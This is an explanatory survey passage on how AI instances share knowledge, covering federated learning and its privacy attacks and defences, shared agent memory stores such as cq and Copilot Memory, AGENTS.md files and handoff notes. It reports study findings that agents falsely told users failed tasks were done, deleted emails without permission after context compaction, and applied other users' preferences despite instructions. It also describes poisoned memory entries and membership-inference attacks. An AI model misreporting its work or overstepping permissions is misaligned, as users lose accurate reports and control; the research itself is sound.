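Suppose hospitals A, B and C have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 patients, and their model has a single weight. Local training moves it to 1 at A, 2 at B and 8 at C. The new shared weight is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2. All three hospitals load it and begin the next round, and no patient record has left its hospital.

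Taking many local steps reduces communication, which matters because a phone may upload less than a megabyte per second. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds than a method that exchanges gradients at every step.

### Client drift

Averaging can go wrong when the clients' data differ. Suppose each hospital's error is half the squared distance between the weight and that hospital's best value, but C treats many people with a disease for which this weight is important, so its errors count six times as much. The weight with the lowest average error over all patients is

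(0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 × 8) / (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 × 6) = 4

If the hospitals average after every small step, they reach 4, because C's steeper error gives it larger gradients. If each one trains to its own best value before averaging, they return to 1, 2 and 8 in every round, and the average stays at 2. Taking fewer local steps reduces this problem, called client drift, but requires more communication.

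Large networks can often fit all the clients' data at once, so the effect may be much milder in practice. DiLoCo's workers did about as well on text sorted by topic as on a random split. In *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Federated Learning*, Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2020) trained a small next-word prediction model that was about equally accurate whether each client held one person's writing or a random mixture.

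### What updates reveal

An update can reveal the data it was computed from. In the two-weight model from the gradient example, the gradient is the prediction error multiplied by the inputs, so copy A's gradient of (−4, 0) shows that its second input was zero. In a similar example from McMahan and colleagues, a model only counts words, and its non-zero gradients reveal exactly which words a person typed.

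Gradient inversion applies the same idea to larger networks. The attacker guesses an input, computes its gradient, and adjusts the guess until its gradient matches the one the client sent. This gets harder when the client averages gradients over many examples.

In membership inference, an attacker only tries to find out whether a client trained on a particular text. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack for a server that sees each client's gradients. These gradients are combinations of the network's internal representations of the training texts. The server computes the representation of a suspected text and checks whether it can rebuild that representation from the gradients. With gradients from a single round, the attack was nearly 100% accurate in most tests on four language models, the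 largest with 14 billion weights.

Other clients can attack too, using only the shared model. In *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) had four clients fine-tune Llama models on emails from the energy company Enron, using each email only once. They then gave the shared model the first 80% of a training email. The version with 8 billion weights completed the rest almost word for word in 0.4% of cases during the first ten rounds, and in 1.6% during rounds 41 to 50. Larger models leaked more, and comparing successive versions of the shared model made the attack stronger. These leaks suggest that particular content from one client can survive averaging when there are only four clients.

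### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server. Every pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The hospitals' weighted contributions are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. Suppose A and B agree on 5, A and C on 3, and B and C on 9. A sends 0.6 + 5 + 3 = 8.6, B sends 0.6 − 5 + 9 = 4.6, and C sends 0.8 − 3 − 9 = −11.2. The total is still 2 because the random numbers cancel. Real systems draw the random numbers from such a large range that one client's message reveals nothing about its update.

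With secure aggregation, the server can't check individual contributions, so it can't distinguish a client with the right diagnosis from one with the wrong diagnosis. Secure aggregation also doesn't stop the finished model from reproducing its training text.

Differential privacy limits what the finished model can reveal about any one client. Let D and D′ be two groups of clients that differ only in whether one client takes part, and let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outcomes,

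Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Apart from the small allowance δ, one client can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. This factor is 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 22,000 when ε is 10, so a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. A weaker version of the guarantee protects only single examples. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), about Google's phone keyboard, explains that this may not be enough because one person contributes many examples.

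*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) adapts federated averaging to protect whole clients.

1. Clipping shortens any update Δ that is longer than a limit c:

   Δ → Δ × min(1, c / |Δ|)

2. The server averages the m clipped updates and adds random noise to every weight, with standard deviation

   σ = zc / m

   A larger z gives a smaller ε.

Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues used this method on phones with Spanish-language data in *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data* (2020). The limit on each phone's update was 0.8, each round used 20,000 phones, and the noise had a σ of 0.000032. One phone could move the average by at most 0.8 / 20,000 = 0.00004, which is about as much as the noise in any one direction. If all the phones sent the same update, they could move the average by 0.8, or 25,000 times the noise.

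Deng and colleagues report that their attack works even against strong differential privacy. But if ε is 1, an attacker who starts with even odds can be right at most about 73% of the time. Accuracy near 100% would therefore require a much larger ε, or access to something the guarantee doesn't cover, such as the updates that reach the server before it adds noise.

### Common findings and lone discoveries

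Suppose many companies train a shared coding model with differential privacy applied to each company's whole contribution, and only one of them has found out why a library drops its last batch. If p is the chance that the finished model can identify the cause without that company's contribution, including the contribution raises the chance to at most e^ε × p + δ. When p is one in a million, ε is 1 and δ is negligible, the chance is still below three in a million.

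If 16 companies know the cause, the factor rises to e¹⁶, or about nine million, which is too large to restrict anything. Ramaswamy and colleagues calculate that a guarantee of (1, 10⁻⁸) for one user weakens to (16, 0.53) for a group of 16. Differential privacy between clients therefore suppresses what only one client found, which is often the discovery most worth sharing, but it can pass on what many found.

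This follows from the definition, so no training method can avoid it while keeping ε small. Deployed systems often have a larger ε, or no proven value at all, so it helps to test what they learn. Ramaswamy and colleagues created artificial phones containing meaningless five-word phrases and included them in training alongside real ones. They then gave the model the first two words of each phrase and checked whether the right ending was among its top five predictions.

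| Phones with the phrase | Copies on each phone | Expected times seen in training | Phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 230,000 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 14 | 64,400 | 1 of 3 |
| 16 | 1 | 18,400 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 14 | 257,600 | 3 of 3 |

The phrases in the first and last rows appeared in training about equally often, but the model learned only the ones that 16 phones shared. This result comes from a single run with three phrases per row. However, the artificial phones took part 10 to 100 times as often as real ones, which should have made it easier to learn a phrase from one phone.

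The noise may not be the main cause, however. Thakkar and colleagues planted 90 phrases, each shared by 4 to 103 users, in text from the programming site Stack Overflow and trained models on it in several ways. They counted a phrase as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any of two million random alternatives.

| Training method | Phrases memorised | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
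| Ordinary training on shuffled text | 52 to 54 | 61 to 62 |
| Federated averaging, shuffled text | 65 | 57.3 |
| Federated averaging, text grouped by user | 26 | 58.2 |
| The same, with clipping | 11 | 61.5 |
| The same, with clipping and noise | 12 | 68.5 |

Most of the reduction in memorisation came from grouping each user's text together, which confined a phrase to a few clients in each average. Clipping reduced memorisation further. Adding noise after that did not change the count, but it made the model's predictions worse. Leaving out the noise would therefore do little to preserve something that only one client in a large federation learned. This is partly because averaging shrinks whatever only one participant learned, as it does in a merge of three thousand copies.

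Results from a larger model are consistent with the argument, though its developers trained it centrally. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) describes a language model with a billion weights and an ε of at most 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and McKenna explain that the model essentially can't supply a fact that appears in only one passage, but generally can supply one that appears in many. It performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier, so privacy at this level also means losing a lot of common knowledge.

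The argument depends on whether the privacy guarantee covers single patients or whole hospitals. If it covers single patients, the shared model can still learn a pattern that one hospital sees in 500 of them. Covering whole hospitals would keep the pattern out, but the added noise would mean a small federation could hardly train at all. With four clients and the same noise multiplier z as in the Spanish keyboard model, the noise vector across that model's 1.3 million weights would be more than 200 times as long as the largest possible average update.

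Suppressing lone findings also has benefits. Text that only one phone contains is more likely to be a password or a typing mistake than a discovery, and a diagnosis that only one agent reached is more likely to be wrong. A company that recognises a useful discovery can publish it, and once others confirm it, their updates will include it too. The loss is therefore greatest for knowledge that its holder hasn't noticed or can't put into words.

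### Phone keyboards

Google's keyboard, Gboard, was an early large-scale use of federated learning. Its Spanish model took about three weeks and 2,000 rounds to train. The model's first suggestion was right 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.2% for the older system. *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning* (2022) reports that Google later launched the first language model trained on user data with a formal privacy guarantee for each user. By 2023, the company required differential privacy for all new Gboard language models trained with federated learning.

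Gboard also uses differential privacy to find new words. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025), in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, describe a system that counts words missing from the phones' dictionaries, adds noise to the counts and keeps only the words above a threshold. It found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. The designers want rare words filtered out here, since a word that only one person types doesn't belong in everyone's dictionary.

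Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that when a Japanese model was trained on the phones themselves, only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones contributed over 38 days. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished.

In Google's new system, phones encrypt their training examples and upload them to secure hardware on the company's servers. Only programs that Google has published in advance can decrypt them. The system collected 17.8 million uploads for the Japanese model in about six days. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months and used a third of the privacy budget, with no significant change in users' typing speed.

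In Google's new system for federated learning, the data leaves the phone. Google now defines federated learning by clients' control of their data instead of by where the computation happens. So far the system has trained models with up to 10 million weights, and a model with a trillion weights would be 100,000 times larger.

### Language models across institutions

Institutions have far more computing power than phones, so they can train much larger models together. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects at US national laboratories. In one, Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos trained Llama 3 models with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights on recent scientific papers, with the papers split evenly among the three. The laboratories then moved the system to classified computers and trained models on proprietary data that they couldn't pool.

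The second project gives better evidence of shared learning. Four supercomputers at three laboratories used more than 1,700 GPUs to fine-tune a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. Each machine had data for different chemistry tasks, such as predicting reactions or the properties of molecules. After eight rounds of federated averaging, the shared model's test error fell from 1.39 to 0.37, lower than that of any model trained at a single site. The sites had so combined their specialised knowledge, although this comparison doesn't show how much better a model trained on pooled data would have been.

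With only four clients, each site strongly influences the average. In the three-laboratory project, only the weights pass between sites, and the laboratories rely on security controls and reviews before release to limit what those weights reveal. Kotevska and colleagues point out that nobody has yet validated methods for measuring how much information the weights leak at this scale, and that the newer kinds of differential privacy have worked only in controlled tests.

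Results from health and finance are harder to find. Kotevska and colleagues discuss NeuroFL, a Canadian platform for brain research, mainly for its lessons on running a federation. Daly and colleagues mention systems that train on hospitals' medical records and banks' fraud data, but these systems are not evidence about large language models.

The laboratories' first technical obstacle was memory, because the server has to combine several copies of the 70-billion-weight model, each about 130 gigabytes. Compressing the updates and streaming them from files solved this. Long runs also had to be able to resume after crashes instead of starting again. The biggest remaining delay comes from waiting for the slowest site, because supercomputers put jobs in unpredictable queues. A method that takes the queues into account reached its target accuracy 60% faster than standard methods. For models with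 a trillion weights, Kotevska and colleagues consider exchanging all the weights impractical and propose sending small adapters or selected changes instead.

Cloud systems in health research avoid the memory problem, but their participants come and go, and the least available one still holds up each round. Legal approvals and contracts there also take longer than the computing. Kotevska and colleagues conclude that federations fail most often because people and institutions don't coordinate.

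## Shared memory stores and skill libraries

Federated learning and the other methods described so far all change a model's weights. A memory store is a database of saved experience that instances write to and search. It doesn't change the weights, so other instances can use an entry as soon as it is saved. But every time an instance needs an entry, it has to find it and use some of its context to read it.

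### How an entry gets in and out

Suppose a company's coding agents share a memory store, and one of them has just learned why a library drops its last batch.

1. The agent writes an entry, which already leaves out some of what it learned.
2. The store checks the entry. A filter can remove passwords and customers' names, and a test, a person or other agents can confirm that the fix works.
3. The store indexes the entry. It can attach tags, such as the library's name and version, or compute an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings.
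4. Another agent searches the store, either before it starts work or when it gets stuck, and receives the few entries that match best.
5. That agent reads the entries and decides whether they apply to its own task.
6. The store corrects, merges or deletes entries that turn out to be wrong or out of date.

A mistake at any stage can keep other agents from using the discovery. If the first agent tags its entry with the name of the billing program instead of the library, agents working on other programs won't find it.

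### Records, lessons and skills

An entry can be the record of a whole task, a lesson distilled from it, or a skill that other agents can run. Accounts of skill libraries usually start with Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft. It wrote small programs for tasks in the game, filed the successful ones under descriptions of what they did, and used them in later programs. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Voyager with two other early systems, Reflexion and ExpeL, which saved feedback and lessons in words. These systems mainly helped an agent reuse its own experience.

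For the library fault, the record would be the whole debugging session, including the wrong guesses, and only the record would show how the agent found the cause. The lesson would give the symptom, the cause and the workaround in a few sentences. The skill might be a function that writes all pending records to disk and then closes the file. An agent can call the function without understanding the fault, but only in a program written in the same language.

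### Retrieving what another agent did next

Kim, He and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, built a store of task records for a population of agents based on 34 different models. They tested it on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebArena, a set of tasks on websites.

Most of a long record is irrelevant at any given moment, so they cut the records into short pieces and indexed each piece by the situation it started from. Let x be the task, oₜ what the agent sees at step t, and τₜ that observation together with the action the agent then took. The store computes an embedding f of the task, the last five steps and the current view, and files the next five steps under it:

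f(x, τₜ₋₅, …, τₜ₋₁, oₜ) → (τₜ, …, τₜ₊₄)

An agent that searches from a similar situation therefore gets what an earlier agent did next. In the full version, a second program, the reranker, reorders the 20 closest matches and passes on only the best one. Kim and colleagues trained it on how much each piece had helped, measured as an agent's score with the piece minus its score without it.

| Method | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld steps per task | WebArena success |
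|---|---|---|---|
| No store | 47.1% | 11.8 | 18.2% |
| Closest match | 55.1% | 11.2 | 20.5% |
| Reranker that did best on ALFWorld | 64.3% | 10.3 | 20.5% |

The gain on ALFWorld is large, but on WebArena it is two more tasks out of 88, which is weak evidence of any benefit. Some of the stored ALFWorld records may come from homes with the same layout as the test homes, though never from the test tasks. Even so, agents that could retrieve only records of other types of household task succeeded 59.9% of the time, so part of the gain wasn't specific to the type of task.

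Three contributors produced 98.6% of the ALFWorld store, but the other 31 supplied almost a third of the pieces that agents retrieved. A contributor's capability made little difference to how much its records helped, which is less surprising given that the store accepted only successful attempts. *CoMIC* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also draws lessons from failed attempts, and it requires a confidence score of 0.75 out of 1 to store a lesson from a weak agent, compared with 0.60 for one from a stronger agent.

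### When another agent's experience helps

Sharing helps most when the agent reading the shared memory has no relevant experience of its own, as with the three thousand agents that meet the library fault for the first time. Hu and colleagues tested this with ShareMem, a system in which each user's agent has a private memory and also contributes to a shared one. They gave 20 simulated users tasks on recorded web pages and varied how many of the test websites each user's own memory covered. When it covered none of them, the shared memory raised the share of correct steps by 4.10 percentage points. The gain was 1.30 points when it covered half, and there was no real difference (−0.13 points) when it covered nearly all of them.

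The gains were modest even there. With one of the four models, agents got 36.9% of steps right without any memory, 43.1% with their own memories of other websites, and 47.2% when shared memory was added. Across all four models, sharing added 2.4 to 4.1 points on websites, 1.3 to 2.5 points on personal errands such as deliveries and travel, and 0.2 to 2.9 points on coding.

When shared experience misleads an agent, the cause is often another user's preferences. A procedure for writing a function may suit everyone in a company, even if one employee's naming rules don't. ShareMem therefore shares the procedure with a reminder of which preferences to look up, and each agent looks them up in its own user's memory. When Hu and colleagues shared the preferences too, one model's coding score was 50.1, compared with 56.9 when it had only its own user's preferences. Some agents applied other users'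 preferences even though these were labeled by user and the agents were instructed not to apply them.

Relevant entries also do more harm when they are bad. Replacing human demonstrations with the agents' own, less reliable attempts lowered performance by 5.9 points with shared memory and 1.5 points with private memory. The private memories in this test held nothing about the website in question, so they had less influence on what the agent did.

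It isn't clear that a bigger store is better. Kim and colleagues enlarged their ALFWorld store from 10% to 100% of its full size, and success rose at every stage. Hu and colleagues compared a coding store that agents could edit with one they could only add to. The editable stores ended with 40, 17 and 1 entries in three trials and had an average score of 69.3. The add-only stores each grew to more than 460 entries and averaged 65.7. A likely reason is that an agent received only five entries per search, so near-copies of one lesson could crowd out the rest. More entries help if they cover new situations. However, the trial with a single shared entry had the best score, which suggests that some of the difference came from the private memories, which the researchers rebuilt for each trial.

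### Deciding which lessons to share

If every agent's lessons went straight into the shared store, one lucky success could spread a useless habit. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemCo*, set a rule for when a lesson should leave an agent's local memory. The system first removes details that hold only in one place. Where a particular kettle stands remains local, for example, while the advice to fill a container before heating it can be shared. The system then counts the episodes that support the lesson, n⁺, and those that contradict it, n⁻. With s as their sum, the lesson's score is

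W = [n⁺ + z²/2 − z √(n⁺n⁻/s + z²/4)] / (s + z²)

The score is a cautious estimate of how often a lesson holds, and it is lower when there is little evidence. Liao and colleagues set z to about 1.64, which corresponds to 95% confidence, and shared every lesson with a score of at least 0.35.

| Supporting episodes | Contradicting episodes | Score | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.27 | No |
| 2 | 0 | 0.43 | Yes |
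| 3 | 1 | 0.36 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | 0.27 | No |
| 50 | 50 | 0.42 | Yes |

The rule rejects lessons supported by only one success, but a lesson can still pass with two good episodes from the same agent, or with 100 episodes in which it failed half the time. The rule also counts episodes as independent evidence, even though copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

Liao and colleagues had four agents collect experience in different kinds of ALFWorld home, then tested them in homes with new layouts. Using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the agents completed 97.5% of tasks, compared with 87.2% for the best rival memory system and 79.7% without stored memory. The rule for choosing which lessons to share contributed little to this gain. When lessons were chosen by raw success rate instead, the store held 736 lessons rather than 426, and success in new layouts fell by only 1.4 percentage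 points.

Choosing what to show the agent mattered much more. MemCo picks entries that fit the current state, the stage of the task and the goal. When the agent instead received five local and five shared entries each time, success in new layouts fell by 16 points. MemCo's advantage also depended on the model. With GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, MemCo completed 50.0% of tasks in new layouts, and its closest rival completed 49.3%.

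### Public stores for coding agents

All these experiments ran inside one research group's system. Two organisations have tried to build stores that any coding agent could use.

Peter Wilson of Mozilla.ai proposed the first, called cq, in March 2026. His draft, *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (2026), describes three tiers: a local store on one machine, a store for an organisation, and a public commons. Each entry has a short summary, a fuller explanation, a recommended action, tags, a record of who approved it, and a date after which confidence in it drops. Wilson's example is an entry about a payment service that reports success even when it has refused a request. If an entry proves useful, its owner can nominate it for the next tier, while the original stays in its current one. A person reviews the nomination after the company's own details are removed. Reviewers can also combine similar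 nominations from several companies into one general entry.

Each entry in cq starts with a confidence of 0.5. A confirmation adds 0.1 and a report that the entry is wrong or stale subtracts 0.15, so confidence rises over time only if more than 60% of the reports are confirmations. The draft also gives weight to where confirmations come from, since three agents from three organisations may be better evidence than 800 agents from two.

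Much of this is still planned. When Mozilla.ai launched a hosted version, *cq exchange*, users could keep private entries and search the commons, but only the company's staff could add to it. The service did not yet offer stores for organisations, although companies could run their own server. An outside review of the code, *cq*, found working local and private stores and a review queue, but classed the commons and most of the identity and safety features as designs. There is more evidence of interest than of use. The project had more than 1,100 stars on GitHub, while a May 2026 copy of *cq Skill*, its page in one directory of agent add-ons, showed 12 installs. The true number is certainly higher, because people can install cq in other ways. The draft's figures of 847 confirmations for one entry and 12,000 tokens saved are illustrative.

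The question-and-answer site Stack Overflow launched a similar service in June 2026. In its announcement, Stack Overflow (2026) asks agents to search before they work on a problem, draft a post if they solve something new, and report whether other agents' posts worked. Posts can be open questions, accounts of a debugging session, or reusable designs. The library fault would suit a debugging account, which records what the agent tried, what worked and why. The service instructs agents to show each draft to the person they work for before publishing it, and links each agent to that person's account and reputation.

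The announcement gives no figures for usage or time saved. The site's existing members disliked the idea. According to the blog post *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents*, the announcement on the members' forum had a score of minus 48, and all twelve answers were critical. Members asked how the company would make money from readers that don't look at advertisements, and objected that the new posts lacked the open licence of the old ones. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* notes that incentives are a practical question for developers too. Writing and approving a post takes effort and mostly benefits strangers.

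The clearest case of a shared store in everyday use is GitHub's Copilot, which saves short facts about a repository, the folder that holds a project's code, and shares them among its coding, code review and command-line agents. GitHub announced in March that individual subscribers no longer had to turn this memory on (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). The store is narrower because each memory belongs to one repository, so an entry about the library fault would help only later agents on the billing program.

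### Wrong and poisoned entries

Some wrong entries may be deliberate. An attacker could plant a convincing fix that contains harmful code, and a company could fill a public store with advice to buy its own product. Wilson's draft warns that rich contributors might treat financial penalties for bad entries as an advertising expense. The draft relies instead on confirmation from varied sources, automatic filters, human review and warnings about anyone who contributes too much on one subject. Techstrong.it reports that some developers doubt these safeguards will work. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their own store has no defence against malicious contributors.

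One defence is to attach evidence that the reader can check. Copilot's memories cite the lines of code that support them, and agents check those lines before relying on a memory. GitHub (2026) tested this by planting memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or non-existent lines. In every test case, the agents noticed the contradiction and corrected the memory. This is encouraging, but the agents had the relevant code in front of them. If a memory describes how an external payment service behaves, the repository may contain nothing to check it against.

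### Entries that go out of date

A correct entry can become wrong when the software it describes changes. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage with six models and three small services (a calendar, a task list and a mail program). Each service had two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar required the agent to list invitees under "attendees", and the other required "guests". When an agent used the old name, the calendar gave no error message and saved an event with nobody invited.

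An agent first completed a task on one version, then did a similar task on the same version or the other one. With complete documentation available, agents without earlier experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, and agents with valid experience succeeded in all of them. Agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 26% to 49%. They rarely looked anything up and repeated what had worked before, sometimes even when the tool's description already showed the new field.

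In a further test, more outdated experience lowered the success rate, from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. With valid experience, the rate stayed between 97% and 100%.

These agents relied on their own experience, mostly from the same conversation, so the numbers don't apply directly to a shared store. Outdated experience lowered performance by 20 to 30 percentage points when it came from a memory file, retrieved notes or a saved skill, compared with 53 when it came from the conversation. Agents with notes also looked things up more often. No agent in this experiment read another agent's entry, which it might trust more or less than its own.

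Warnings did little. A version number and a notice that the service had changed raised success from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation worked only when it stood next to the request and the documentation contained the answer:

| Added to the request | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| Read the documentation first | 99% | 25% |
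| Check the saved result afterwards | 91% | 69% |

Checking the result helped in both cases, but it more than doubled the number of calls to the model.

The failures were also hard to detect from outside. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with outdated experience and complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done. This is a serious problem for cq and Stack Overflow, which judge entries largely by what agents report. An agent that follows a stale entry and wrongly believes it succeeded may confirm the entry and raise its score. Similarly, according to the blog post about Stack Overflow's service, test results are a more reliable signal than an agent's own account.

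Both Copilot and cq also use time limits. GitHub (2026) deletes Copilot's memories after 28 days, and the cq draft lowers an entry's confidence if nobody confirms it for 90 days. Time limits clear out forgotten entries, but they don't depend on whether the software has changed. With a 28-day limit, the workaround could stay in the store for almost four weeks after the library's maintainers repair the fault, or be deleted while agents still need it. Attaching a short test to the entry would make it safer. The test would write an exact multiple of the batch size and count the records on disk, so an agent could check in seconds whether the fault was still there.

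## Notes passed from one instance to the next

An agent reads a note in full before it starts work, whereas it has to search a memory store for the entries it needs. Coding agents use notes to keep standing instructions, to continue after their context fills up, and to hand unfinished work to a successor.

### Instruction files in a repository

Many software projects keep a file of advice for coding agents next to the code, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. More than 60,000 open-source repositories have one. Agents load the file at the start of a session, and some also load further files when they open a subfolder, as *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes. If someone adds a line about the library that drops its last batch, every later agent on that project will read it, whichever model the agent runs on.

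In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They gave four coding agents 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written such a file, and 300 tasks from popular projects that had none. Developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and model-generated files lowered it by 0.5% to 2%, but none of these changes was statistically significant. The model-generated files raised costs by 20% to 23%, and the developer-written files by up to 19%.

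The agents did follow the instructions. They used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which cost money but didn't help them solve more tasks. Most files included an overview of the project, but this didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

Other results are more favourable. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that an instruction file cut the median completion time by 29% and the average amount of text the agent wrote by 20%. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reviews the mixed evidence and cites a finding that the most helpful instructions are prohibitions, such as telling the agent not to reorganise unrelated code. This makes sense, because an agent can explore the folders but can't see which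 changes the owners don't want. Likewise, a line about the lost batch should be useful because the library's documentation doesn't mention the fault.

Agents also follow these files when the files are wrong. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) summarises an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex followed an out-of-date file in about 90% of their choices.

### Summaries and reports to a successor

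Compaction replaces a full context with a summary. The summary usually preserves the goal and the next steps, but it can lose conditions the user set. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but to wait for permission before deleting any. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction to wait.

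In larger tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. That figure includes two simple methods that kept none, while GPT-5.4-mini kept between 7% and 98%, depending on the kind of conversation. When Wang and colleagues used a separate program to collect the user's conditions and add them to the summary, more than 90% survived. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) found that an agent working from a summary could finish as many tasks as before but take many extra steps to recover what the summary had left out, although this didn't happen in a second environment.

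KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured the same kind of cost when one agent takes over from another. They interrupted a Qwen model at 181 points in 75 coding tasks and had a successor continue from the half-edited code. The successor received nothing else, or the full log of the first agent's work, or notes written from that log. These are the results when the successor was also Qwen:

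| What the successor received | Tasks solved | Median number of actions and tool results | Typical length of opening prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 46.4% | 99 | 7,200 characters |
| Full log | 52.5% | 41 | 87,000 characters |
| Free-form notes | 51.4% | 53 | 9,800 characters |
| Notes with fixed headings | 50.8% | 55 | 10,000 characters |

Notes nearly halved the work, but their effect on the number of solved tasks was too small to be statistically significant. A weaker successor, Devstral, gained more. It solved 34.3% of tasks with only the code, about 44% with notes and 49.2% with the full log. Code is a fairly good record of what an agent did, so a capable successor can usually work out the rest, given enough time. Code is less helpful with failed attempts, and successors with only the code needed the most steps when the first agent had already failed a test and changed something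 in response.

### Eight lives or eight agents

If a successor does badly, either the first agent never understood the problem or it understood and left something out of the note. Researchers can't tell which happened in real coding tasks, because they don't know exactly what the first agent had worked out. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) therefore built 56 small text worlds whose rules form a short list of facts.

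An agent plays one life at a time without being told the goal. It reads a screen, types a few actions and continues until it reaches the goal, runs out of moves or triggers a rule that ends the life. Its score is the number of marks it earned, from 0 to 5. Each life has the same rules but a different layout or starting position, so a list of winning moves wouldn't help the next player. The rules always fit into 300 characters. The weakest model reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with a note by the world's designer and in 0.6% without a note.

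One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials by whether they are off, dim, bright or blinking. The first button starts a timed operation and earns a mark. The second button completes the operation only if the dials are right and the agent has made one other move first. If the agent makes three moves after the first button without completing the operation, everything stops. Four completions earn all the marks.

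Suppose the first agent succeeds once, when a lamp is dim and its dial is at the second setting. It writes a note that the second setting works. During the second agent's run the lamp is blinking, so the agent fails when it follows the note. It then writes that the second setting is dangerous. Someone who could see both runs might notice that the lamp had changed, but the third agent has only the latest note.

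Liu compared a lone agent with a chain of eight agents. The lone agent played eight lives and remembered everything, while each agent in the chain played one life. Every agent in the chain received a note of at most 300 characters from the one before, and wrote a new note based on that note and its own life. The table gives average marks, which for the lone agent and the chain cover only the last four lives.

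| Model | No information | Chain | Lone agent | Designer's note | Share of learning lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% |

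The last column divides the gap between the lone agent and the chain by what the lone agent gained from its history. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the lone agent gained 1.22 marks from its history and the chain scored 0.58 marks lower, or 48% of that gain. A chain of eight agents ended up about where the lone agent had been after four lives for four of the models, and after two and a half or three lives for the other two.

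### What causes the loss

The chain differs from the lone agent in three respects. The player changes, the past has to fit into 300 characters, and each writer works from an earlier note. Liu separated these with two more chains. In one, each new agent received the complete record of all earlier lives instead of a note. In the other, players still received only 300 characters, but whoever wrote the note could read the complete record first. If M is the lone agent's score, F the score with full records, C the score with notes written from full records and R the score of the ordinary chain, then

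M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

The first difference is the cost of changing the agent, the second is the cost of compressing once, and the third is the cost of compressing repeatedly. Liu measured all three on the ten worlds where each model lost most. The results, in marks, were:

| Model | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
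| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 |

Liu could not reliably detect any loss from changing the agent, and new Astra agents did slightly better than the one that had been there throughout. Writing each note from the full record recovered 70% of the loss for Sol and 82% for Astra. Astra's figure is inflated because the slight gain from changing agents reduces its total loss. Repeated compression accounts for 60% of Astra's combined loss from single and repeated compression. Terra recovered only 40% of its loss, and lost about as much from compressing once as from compressing repeatedly. Across all 56 worlds, notes written from the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks Sol lost.

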